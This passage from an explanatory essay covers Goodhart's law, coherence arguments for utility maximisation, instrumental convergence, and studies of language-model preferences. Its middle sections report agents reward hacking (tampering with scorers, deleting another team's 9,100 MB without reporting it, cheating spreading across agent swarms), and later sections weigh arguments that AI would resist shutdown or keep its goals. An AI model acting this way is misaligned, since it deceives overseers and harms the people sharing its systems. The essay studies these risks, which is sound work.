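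In their experiments this rule prevented every decline, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. This is because it has to stop the optimisation as soon as any true reward within the angle might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. If simple hours were worth 2 and hard hours 1, for example, the AI would still stop at 4 simple hours and 6 hard ones, for a value of 14 instead of a possible 20.

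Somebody also has to supply the angle. If the council wrongly believed it was at most 20 degrees, the threshold would be 1.08 and the AI would continue until the judges heard no hard cases.

### How quickly large errors become rare

Optimisation can also mean generating many plans and keeping those with the highest scores. Each score is then

score = true value + error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that when error and value are independent, the result of optimising a proxy depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. If the error has a light tail, as a bell curve does, and value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit as the required score rises. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the value's, the expected value eventually falls back to that of a randomly chosen plan.

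To see why, suppose an AI draws up city plans whose true value is a whole number, and each extra point of value is ten times rarer. One plan in 10 is worth at least 1, one in 100 at least 2, and so on. In the light-tailed case, errors follow the same pattern. In the heavy-tailed case, one plan in 8 has an error of at least 1, one in 27 at least 2, and one in (n + 1)³ at least n. The average true value of the plans that the council keeps is then:

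| Score required | Light-tailed error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| At least 2 | 1.08 | 0.59 |
| At least 10 | 5.1 | 0.16 |

With light-tailed errors, a score of 10 is about as hard to reach through error as through value, so a high score usually contains some of each. Only about one plan in a billion scores that high. With heavy-tailed errors, one plan in 1,300 does, nearly always because of one huge error. The council would do better to accept any plan that scores at least 2.

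For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough guide to how selective the council can safely be. If the correlation between score and value is 0.9, which is high by social science standards, the council should keep at least about the top half of the plans. At 0.99, it can keep as few as the top 14%. To pick only the top 1% safely, it needs a correlation of 0.99995.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real errors are heavy-tailed by looking at reward models, the programs that imitate human ratings when developers train chatbots. One model's scores for 16,000 computer-written texts roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light-tailed errors. But other researchers had found that training against reward models for too long makes answers worse, and light-tailed errors can't explain that if they are independent of value. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent,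 because whatever wrongly raises the score may also make the answer bad.

Independence is the weakest part of the theory. An assessor who judges ordinary plans well may be unable to judge one that an AI has written to persuade her, in which case the most manipulative plans produce the largest errors.

Even harmless-looking dependence between true value and error can spoil the result, and removing some errors can make selection less useful. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and errors follow one with a standard deviation of 2. If the two are independent, a plan that scores 10 is worth 2 on average. Now suppose the assessors make errors only on plans worth between −1 and 1, and judge all others perfectly. A plan that scores 10 is now worth only about 0.6 on average, because it is almost certainly an ordinary plan with a large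 error. However high a score the council demands, the average never gets above 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but a plan worth 1 needs a smaller error to reach a very high score than a plan worth 0 does, so the average approaches 1.)

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) worked out two cases without assuming that value and error are independent. If both follow bell curves and value varies more, selecting harder still raises value without limit, even though the score gradually becomes useless for ranking the plans that remain. If errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where value is lowest, selecting harder pushes the expected value towards its minimum. In one example of this second case, plans are worth 1 on average before selection, but those that score above 20 are worth about 1/400 on average.

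### AI agents that pass the check and miss the purpose

Researchers say an AI is reward hacking when it satisfies the check on a task without doing what the task was for. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models did this across 25 scenarios. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen had rates of 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

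According to Faisal, the scenarios use 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its point, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using. This freed the space, but the agent finished without reporting what it had deleted.

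Reward hacking rates vary too widely for the behaviour to be an inevitable result of using capable agents. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest models available and cheats least. But the scenarios are Gray Swan's own, so the rates don't carry over directly to office work. The rates are also proxies for honesty, and training a model to score well on the scenarios might make them a less reliable measure of it. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data.

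Cheating can greatly inflate benchmark scores. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, had 22 models attempt 23 cybersecurity exercises and audited every run. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but they solved the exercises without cheating only 26.1% of the time. The pass rate therefore overstated their honest performance by more than half.

Cheating is hard to detect because human inspectors and AI judges both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in computer tasks so that a program can tell when an agent takes one. This gives a reliable count of how often agents take the planted shortcuts, but it can't reveal shortcuts that nobody thought of. NIST, the US standards agency, and the UK AI Security Institute warn that their own reviews of test records may have missed some cheating.

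A city would probably use many agents, and cheating can spread among them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that the system accepted any work that passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Having an AI reviewer reject the cheat gave little protection, since 34% still cheated afterwards. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A council that kept rejected work on file as a warning might therefore teach its agents to cheat.

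### What the remedies give up

Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies so that their errors partly cancel. If four measures have independent errors of the same size, averaging them halves the typical error. Taking the median protects against a single large error. If three assessors score a plan 3, 4 and 50, the average is 19 but the median is 4. Neither method helps with errors that the measures share. For example, a court's number of closed cases, waiting times and cost per case would all improve if its judges stopped listening to witnesses.

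Capping a score removes heavy tails entirely, but it can also hide real extremes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading AI that, if its reward is capped, has no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. If a council counted every harm as at most £10 million, its AI would rate a fire that destroyed a large hospital and a flood that destroyed the city as equally bad, because both cost more than the cap.

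Another approach is to leave the AI uncertain about the objective, as Russell recommends. Karwowski and colleagues derive a training method that maximises the worst result over all true rewards within a given angle of the proxy. A simpler version would work in the court. Suppose the AI doesn't know whether hard hours are worth twice as much as simple ones or half as much. If it splits the day equally, the value is 15 either way, and any other split risks a lower value. If it knew which kind of case mattered more, it could reach 20. Splitting the day equally therefore gives up a quarter of the possible value, and it protects the city only if the true objective is among those the AI considers.

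An alternative to stopping early is to let an AI optimise fully but penalise it for straying from behaviour that people already know. Chatbot developers commonly use a penalty called KL divergence. If an AI makes a situation occur once in 10 cases instead of once in 1,000, that adds about 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.001) = 0.46 to the penalty. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are heavy-tailed, an AI can get an enormous score from rare errors while its penalty stays close to zero and the true value doesn't improve.

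Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a harsher penalty, chi-squared divergence, to which the same change adds about 0.1²/0.001 = 10. They apply it to the situations the AI brings about as well as to its choice of actions. They proved that a large enough penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in the true goal, and that the penalty can be smaller when the proxy is more closely correlated with that goal. It also worked in all four of their settings, including traffic. But the AI has to stay close to what people do now. If courts today never hold hearings by video, an AI with this penalty would have little chance to discover that video hearings work better.

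The most radical proposal is to stop maximising. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) revives an idea of Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Ashby saw achieving a goal as keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits, as a body does with its temperature and blood sugar. The council might ask for hospital queues under 12 weeks, trials within six months, and successful appeals in fewer than 2% of cases. Once every figure is within its limit, the AI has no reason to push any of them so far that it stops measuring what it was meant to measure.

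The formula for closed cases gives a number to every possible working day without listing any of them. Heylighen therefore goes too far when he argues that a complete utility function is impossible because no computer could evaluate every combination of so many variables. He is more convincing when he says that a short formula will leave out things people care about, including some they don't know they care about.

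Limits can also leave things out, and they discard information that a score would keep. Queues of 11 weeks and 2 weeks both pass, so the AI has no reason to prefer the shorter one. If money runs short and the city can't meet every limit, the list doesn't determine which to break. Clerks can still cheat to meet a limit, for instance by registering a case a month late so that it appears to finish within six months.

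A careless instruction could also make the AI maximise one number again. If the council told it to maximise the probability that every figure stays within its limits, it might stockpile beds, judges and money to raise that probability from 99.9% to 99.99%. To avoid this, the council would also have to decide what probability is good enough, and the AI would have to stop trying to raise it once it got there.

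## Whether advanced agents must act as utility maximisers

Several writers on AI safety expect every sufficiently capable agent to end up maximising a single number, whatever its engineers intend. If they are right, telling an AI to stop at "good enough" might achieve little. They rely on coherence arguments, which start from what an agent loses when its preferences conflict.

### Paying to go round in a circle

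In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose an AI has these preferences and will always pay $1 to swap its slice for one it prefers. It starts with a slice of mushroom and $10.

| Swap | Slice it now has | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Mushroom | $10 |
| Mushroom for pineapple | Pineapple | $9 |
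| Pineapple for onion | Onion | $8 |
| Onion for mushroom | Mushroom | $7 |

The AI has the same slice as before and $3 less. If the seller keeps offering swaps, the AI will run out of money after ten. Philosophers call such a series of offers a money pump. They call the AI's strategy dominated, because refusing every swap would have left it with the same pizza and more money.

The AI can stop the loss by reversing any one of its three preferences. Any of the six possible rankings of the three toppings would protect its money. It therefore has a reason to adopt a consistent ranking, but no reason to put onion first.

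Yudkowsky extends the argument to trade-offs with the example of a hospital administrator who wants only to save lives. A liver for one child costs $1 million, while a dialysis machine that saves three people costs $100,000. If he bought the liver instead of ten dialysis machines, he would save one person rather than 30. To save as many people as possible, he has to choose the options that save the most lives per dollar until the money runs out. He then acts as if he had put a price on a life, even if he has never thought about such a price and doesn't care about money.

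Something similar holds if he values some lives more than others. Suppose he gives up saving eight elderly patients to save two children. He then gives up saving one child to save two elderly patients, and the other child to save three. He ends up saving five elderly patients and no children, when he could have saved all eight elderly patients. He could have avoided this by keeping to one exchange rate, as could the self-driving taxi that took extra risk without saving time.

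An agent with inconsistent probabilities can lose money on bets in the same way. If it gave heads a 60% chance and tails a 70% chance, it would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads and 70 cents for one worth $1 on tails. It would spend $1.30 and receive $1 whichever way the coin landed.

Yudkowsky concludes that an agent that avoids all such losses acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Applying this to AI requires a further assumption, which appears in Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, that the process that made an AI powerful also removed its self-defeating habits. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests one way this could happen. Agents with cyclic preferences keep getting poorer, so competition may favour agents that act like maximisers, even if nobody designed them to.

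Yudkowsky accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But he argues that a powerful AI's remaining mistakes may be too subtle for people to notice, so it may still make sense for them to think of the AI as a maximiser.

### Agents whose preferences have gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem supports the first step of this argument, that any agent who isn't an expected utility maximiser is liable to choose a dominated strategy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about trades or losses. The proofs that involve losses either concern only probabilities, as with the coin, or assume from the start that the agent can compare every pair of options.

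The pizza example shows why cycles are costly, but an agent can also fail to be a maximiser because its preferences have gaps. Suppose a city's AI is choosing what to build:

- A is a library with an extra £1,000 of books.
- A− is the same library without the extra books.
- B is a courtroom.

The AI prefers A to A−, but ranks the courtroom, B, neither above nor below either library. It starts with A, and someone offers B in exchange. The AI might accept, since B is not worse than A. Someone then offers A− in exchange for B, and the AI might accept again, since A− is not worse than B. If it makes both swaps, it loses £1,000 of books and gets nothing in return.

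Unlike the pizza buyer, this AI never had to make the swaps, because it did not prefer what it was getting. Thornley points out that it can protect itself with a simple rule of never taking an option worse than one it has already given up. After giving up the library (A), it refuses A−, which is worse, and keeps the courtroom, which is not worse than the library.

Thornley shows that the rule never forces the AI to act against its own preferences, provided that the AI knows in advance what it will be able to choose and that its preferences are transitive. Suppose the AI has given up A and must now choose between B and C. They can't both be worse than A, because the AI would have foreseen this and kept A. So the rule allows at least one of them. If the rule forbids B because it is worse than A, the AI has to take C. But the AI can't prefer B to C, because then both options would be worse than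 A, which was ruled out above.

An AI that does not know what offers are coming can still lose out. But we can blame that on its ignorance rather than its preferences, because even a perfectly consistent agent can regret a trade it made without knowing what would follow.

The rule makes the AI's choices depend on its past. An AI that starts with the courtroom (B) may accept A− in exchange, while one that gave up A to get B will refuse A−. No utility function over the three buildings fits both AIs' choices. The first AI's choice requires A− to be at least as good as B. The second AI chose B over A, so B must be at least as good as A, and therefore better than A−. An AI that follows the rule avoids every loss without maximising any such function.

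Some critics replied that Thornley's objection depends on his definition of a coherence theorem. If the term covers any proof that links avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour to some kind of consistency, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem qualifies and remains relevant to capable agents. Thornley answered that the name makes no difference, because the argument still needs a proof that agents with incomplete preferences must risk self-defeating losses, and nobody has one. He is right, though the theorems may still be a useful guide to agents with complete preferences.

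One critic set him a harder challenge, to describe a powerful and useful AI whose preferences don't rank every pair of options. The research on sharing donor livers suggests an answer. An AI would be useful without a complete ranking if it discarded every rule that was worse than another on all counts and left people to choose among the rest.

### How much an inconsistent agent has to lose

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, tries only to predict what an AI will do, not how it decides. He suspects that the money pump against gaps in preferences may succeed for this purpose. He still rejects the overall argument, partly because nobody has found a money pump for agents that break the continuity condition.

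An AI that puts avoiding a disaster above everything else breaks that condition. It would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of the disaster, and would pay the same to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. Each penny buys a little safety, so the AI never suffers a certain loss, though the second trade may look foolish. Money pumps therefore give no reason to expect that capable agents will abandon absolute priorities, such as always obeying an instruction to shut down.

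Bales also doubts that capable agents will avoid every certain loss. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce the same kind of cycle as the pizza preferences. If cycles were ruinous, companies would probably have changed how they decide. To exploit a board, someone would have to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them, and control the things it wants to trade. Fraud is often easier, and consistent preferences don't protect against it.

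Making an AI's preferences consistent also takes effort that engineers could use to teach it about financial markets, which might save it more money. An AI that trains its own successor may even have a reason to leave a cycle in the successor's preferences. If it prefers mushroom to onion but removes that preference from its successor, the successor may pay to swap mushroom for onion, which the first AI likes less.

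Greater intelligence does not always make an agent more consistent. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer than humans to meeting the conditions of expected utility theory. An agent that notices more differences between situations has more preferences to keep consistent.

The comparison with company boards may be too reassuring. A board makes a few large decisions a year, in private, while an AI that buys supplies for a city might receive thousands of offers an hour from other AIs that are looking for a cycle. Anyone who obtained its code could search the code for one. Bales leaves open how much such differences matter. He expects exploitation to push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they meet often, but not necessarily very close.

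### Any behaviour maximises something

Suppose that all these objections fail and every advanced AI maximises expected utility. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has pointed out that this alone would tell us nothing about what it will do. Imagine a robot that lies on the ground and twitches. We can give it this utility function:

u(history, action) = 1 if the robot would in fact take that action after that history, and 0 otherwise

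The robot scores 1 at every step, so it is a perfect maximiser. A rock can be described as a maximiser in the same way. So can the AI that paid $3 to get its own pizza back, if we suppose that it wanted pineapple first, onion second and mushroom third, and was happy to pay for the variety. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a tourist who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not exploited her, because she wanted to be in Paris for a while.

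If an outcome can include the whole history of what an agent did, no series of trades is certain to be a loss, and the coherence argument rules out no behaviour. If only the final slice and the money count, the pizza buyer does lose, but we have assumed that it cares about those things and not about variety. The argument can't predict anything without a premise about what the agent wants, and money pumps can't provide that premise.

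Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that everything maximises some utility function, but argues that only some things are worth describing as maximisers. If we assume that a chess program wants to win, we can predict something about its moves in new positions. To write down the twitching robot's utility function, we first have to know every twitch, so the function predicts nothing. If treating an AI as a maximiser helps people predict its behaviour, the AI probably does pursue goals in the ordinary sense, but they would learn this by observing the AI rather than from a theorem.

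Many useful kinds of maximiser fall between the twitching robot and an AI whose goal is to rearrange the world. A utility function can score an agent's actions as well as their results. A share-trading AI might score 1 for copying the most profitable trader when that trader's choice is legal, and 1 for making no trade when it isn't. It would never break the law for a larger profit, as long as it could tell what was legal.

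A utility function can also cover only a narrow task. Chess programs play far better than any human, yet they choose only among legal moves and never try to distract their opponents. Similarly, a city could have an AI whose utility function covered only the quality of next week's court timetable. That AI could be as consistent as any theorem requires and still be indifferent to what happened in the city's hospitals.

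### Pressure towards consistency

Grace accepts Shah's logical point but thinks it settles less than people suppose. Even if maximising expected utility is compatible with any behaviour, it may make some behaviour more likely. The important question is whether an agent's choices fit its actual preferences, not ones an observer could invent.

She describes an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for less than it could have had for $5. We could suppose that the assistant simply likes saying yes to salespeople, but if it wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it decides.

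Grace expects such changes to be small. An agent that doesn't mind whether it trades 10 to 15 blue balls for a red ball will probably settle on one exact rate, such as 12, and is unlikely to start strongly preferring one particular sequence of trades. Because it will waste less, it will also get more of what it already wanted. She argues that pressure towards consistency usually makes agents pursue their goals more effectively and seldom produces anything like the twitching robot.

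Grace gives a convincing account of the direction of this pressure but does not claim to know how strong it is. Humans still fall for Allais's puzzle after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four conditions for an agent to reform itself: it must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be spread across many preferences; the likely loss must be large enough to bother with; the agent must treat that loss as a reason to change; and it must be able to alter its own preferences. An AI whose developers fixed its preferences would not meet the last condition, though the developers could change those preferences themselves.

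An AI's owners might also change its preferences even when those preferences are consistent. Grace imagines an AI that values red balls at $15 on Tuesdays and less on other days. The AI has no reason of its own to change, but an owner who would never pay $13 for a red ball has a good reason to change it.

### Whether training and competition favour goals about the world

People who expect advanced AI to want particular results in the world often point to how engineers train it. In reinforcement learning, developers commonly score an agent on how a task turns out. An agent that runs in circles finishes fewer tasks and gets a lower score, so training tends to remove the habit. An agent whose utility function rewarded one exact series of twitches would score badly on almost any such measure.

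This is a better argument than the money pump because it includes the missing premise about what the agent wants. But it depends on what developers score, and they can score how an agent acts as well as what it achieves. Levine also warns that an agent trained on a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its goal, especially in situations unlike those in training. So even an AI trained to close court cases might want something else.

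Competition could have a similar effect. In a classroom stock market game, some pupils may trade only to make a price hit 666. They will soon run out of money, and pupils who trade for profit will then set the prices. AI systems that pursue money, computing power or influence may likewise end up with most of these resources.

But AI systems also compete for customers, and a bank that has to pay the fines may prefer an AI that obeys the law to one that makes slightly more money. Developers could train one AI to maximise profit and a second to copy it only when its actions are legal. The second training run would be expensive but possible. However, the first AI might be dangerous before the second copied it, and people may find it harder to judge an AI's actions as it becomes more capable than they are. The argument for expecting AI to have goals about the whole world is therefore stronger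 for very advanced systems with little supervision than for those a city might use to run its courts.

Even in this case, an AI would not necessarily maximise efficiency everywhere, or human welfare. Yudkowsky writes that his own theorem "says nothing about which things to value more than others". An AI could avoid every money pump, survive every competition and care about the whole world, and still try to make trials as long as possible.

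### Saving resources as a means to other goals

A better reason to expect advanced AI to be efficient is that saving resources helps with almost any goal. Suppose one AI's goal is to close as many court cases as possible and another's is to make trials last as long as possible. Each has 1,000 hours of computing time. If either finds a way to do its planning in 600 hours instead of 900, it has 300 more hours to use on its goal. Both will look for such savings, although their goals are opposed.

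The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many other means are useful in this way. Bostrom's list includes surviving, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources. He uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue the same means.

This kind of efficiency differs from what a council usually means by the word. The second AI would save the council's computing time only to use it to prolong trials. Neither AI would maximise a ratio such as cases per hour, because each aims for a larger total.

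How far an AI would go to get more resources depends on its goal. Bales gives the example of an AI that gains 1 unit of utility for every chess game it wins, anywhere and at any time. That AI can always use another computer, while an AI whose only goal is to win today's game has much less use for one tomorrow.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that Bostrom is too quick to infer that an agent would try to get whatever would be useful to it. A billion pounds would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources or improve its own mind first, since this would delay the milk.

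One reply is that gathering resources would cost a superintelligent AI very little. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't know what is costly for an AI without knowing its desires. This answer is only partly convincing, because a faster AI would spend less time on the same job, and time matters for many goals.

To test the idea more generally, Gallow supposes that an AI's desires are random. Each way the world could go gets a random score, independent of the others, and the AI chooses the option with the highest expected score. For any two options with different expected consequences, the AI is then equally likely to prefer either. With three options, it has at least a 25% chance of choosing each, and with four, at least 12.5%. Random desires therefore give no general advantage to most of the means on Bostrom's list.

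Gallow does find three tendencies, which some simple cases can illustrate:

- The AI leans towards options that leave less to chance. An option with one certain result gets a single random score. An option with 100 equally likely results gets the average of 100 scores, which nearly always falls near the middle, so it is seldom the best or the worst.
- It leans towards options that leave it more choices later. Suppose it sees ten prizes, one a day, and may take only one. Each is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a 90% chance that it will let the first one go.
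- It leans towards keeping its present desires. Suppose that changing them would make it take prize *a*, while keeping them would let it take either *a* or *b*. That gives three possible results, including the change itself. Two of them involve keeping its desires, so it will keep them about two times in three.

The second tendency somewhat supports the idea that an AI would save resources, since savings keep options open. But the choice that keeps more options open isn't always the one that leaves the AI safer or richer. Gallow imagines an AI that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. More of its possible plans begin with playing than with stopping, so an AI with random desires will probably play.

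Gallow's results are strong evidence that rationality alone does not lead to a desire for resources, but weaker evidence about the AI systems that people will actually build. Gallow assigns random scores to every way the world could go, which allows an AI to care about each detail of how it reaches a result, like the twitching robot. But developers train AI to write software, answer questions and win customers, and computing power helps with all of these. Gallow sets aside the objection that training would shape an AI's desires, and concludes that we need to study what future systems are likely to want.

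Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises a different doubt about the argument that an AI will resist shutdown because staying in existence helps with nearly any goal. An AI may have several goals, and resisting shutdown may help with one but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. We can't tell what the AI will do without knowing all its goals and how much weight it gives to each. The argument is even harder to make when resisting shutdown would lead to a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would also frustrate many goals.

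The same doubt applies to saving resources. Suppose an AI wants to close court cases and also wants the public to be able to watch trials. Selling the courtrooms and deciding every case on paper would save a lot of money, which could pay for more judges. Whether the AI would sell them depends on how much it cares about open trials, and it could be consistent either way.

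## Whether today's language models have a single utility function

Coherence arguments are about future AI, but researchers can already check whether the choices of today's language models fit one utility function. An AI that maximised a single quantity in every domain would need such a function to rank outcomes in medicine, money and politics on one scale.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

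Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer and told them to answer only "A" or "B". Because answers can vary, they usually asked each question ten times and in both orders.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats each outcome's utility as varying a little from one answer to the next, along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The outcome with the higher utility at that moment wins, so

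P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If shorter hospital queues have a mean of 1, shorter court delays have a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the AI should choose shorter hospital queues about 84% of the time. A program searches for the means and variances that best match the AI's answers. No set of means and variances can reproduce a cycle, because the formula always gives the outcome with the higher mean a more than 50% chance of being chosen, so a good fit is evidence of a single ordering.

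The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random answers. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

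The researchers also calculated exchange rates between lives in different countries. They fitted a model's utilities for lives in each country with the curve U(N) = a × ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives. If a is 1 for two countries and their values of b differ by 2.3, one life in the country with the higher b is worth about ten in the other, because ln(10) is about 2.3. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, this method implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American ones.

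### What a forced choice leaves out

The ranking of countries may depend on the format of the question. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), researchers repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o. Its answers formed a hierarchy when they had to favour one side, but it consistently valued lives equally when researchers added a neutral option. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a broader test, in which 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends". When asked directly about their preferences, the models gave neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

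A model that gives a neutral answer may still have a ranking, since its developers may have trained it to avoid favouring any nationality. The forced choice may then reveal a real bias, but it can't distinguish a weak preference from none.

Mazeika and colleagues were aware of part of this problem. When GPT-4o was asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option was labelled A. It chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, regardless of the order of the options. The researchers interpret the $3,000 result as indifference, and averaging the two orders gives each option a 50% preference.

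The same answers could come from a model that finds the car and $3,000 incomparable. The small-improvement test could help distinguish indifference from incomparability. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent, an offer of $3,100 should make it choose the money in both orders. The amounts $1,000 and $10,000 are too far from $3,000 to settle this.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

If a model's utilities work like human desires, the model should do better work when offered a reward it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving different animals, and political policies. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

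Each model then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The instructions described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's work came first. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged the results without seeing the offers.

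Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Neither larger differences in utility nor letting the models reason before writing their essays helped.

The models could do better work. When the instructions stressed the importance of performing well, the results won 76.8% of the time and improved reliably in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2%.

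One objection is that the models may not have believed the sponsor was real, in which case even a perfect maximiser would have ignored the offer. But when Zhou and Ackerman offered to fund something harmful, the win rate fell to 40.5% against writing for a contest with no stated prize. That offer was no more believable, yet it changed the writing. However, the models may have acted on a reluctance that developers had trained into them, without weighing the consequences.

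More than half of the main comparisons ended in ties, and the confidence interval does not rule out a small effect. Preferences might also guide a model's decisions without affecting its effort. Slama and colleagues, whom Zhou and Ackerman cite, found that models' preferences matched both the donation advice the models gave and the requests they refused.

### Statements that improve one step at a time

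In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether preferences carry over to new cases. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and turned each into a "ladder" of seven versions, from worst to best. A ladder might run from a very deep recession to a mild one. After checking the ladders, they kept 100 and compared every version with 30 fixed statements.

As a version improves, its win rate against any fixed statement should never fall. Win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% pass this test. If the fifth were 48% instead of 65%, the whole series would fail.

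Across 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting (on or off), an average of 40.5% of the series failed. The failure rate ranged from 19.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning to 89.9% for a version of GLM-4.5 that had received only its initial training. Yet when models directly compared two versions of the same statement, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time.

Reasoning before answering made more difference than size in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family. The table gives the share of series that passed:

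| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it, and the middle-sized model did best in both columns. The benefit of reasoning is less clear elsewhere. With reasoning, Opus 4.6 improved only from 76.0% to 80.1%, and a fully trained version of GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

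The test is strict, because a single dip in six steps is enough to fail. If dips were independent and equally likely at every step, a chance of about 8% per step would produce the average failure rate. Ajayi and colleagues also accept that some neighbouring versions may be too similar for models to tell apart.

The test is lenient in that a model passes even if it rejects all seven versions in favour of the fixed statement, because its win rate stays at zero. Opus 4.6's average win rates were notably flat, which may have helped its score.

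Consistency also varied by subject. With reasoning on, an average of 89% of the series about life and species passed, but only 39% of those about personal freedom. These averages are rough because they cover only four ladders on the first subject and three on the second. If the difference is real, a model could have fairly consistent preferences in one domain and not in another.

### Rankings of moral principles

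Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. One pair was a boy throwing rocks at cows and a student copying a classmate's exam answers. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical wellbeing. Each model made 12 sets of 21 comparisons, one set for each combination of six severity levels and two orders of presentation. The researchers asked each question once and recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer.

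In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking agreed with every comparison, meaning the model had at least a 50% chance of choosing the higher-ranked act. When the researchers raised the threshold to 90%, only 8 sets passed. They also tested whether a model might be drawing at random from several rankings, and found that this could explain the choices in 13 sets.

Even so, 60% is far above chance, because only 0.24% of the possible patterns of choices among seven items form a ranking. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model: 10 of its 12 sets passed the easier test and 6 passed the stricter one.

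Swapping the order of the two acts in every question changed the ranking or the places where it broke down in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok went from ranking physical harm as the worst violation to ranking it as the second least bad.

When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. (The paper makes the same claim about GPT-5.2, but its own table shows the averaged ranking in two of that model's sets.)

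These models answered without reasoning first. Since reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models more consistent, it might have helped here too.

### How the results fit together

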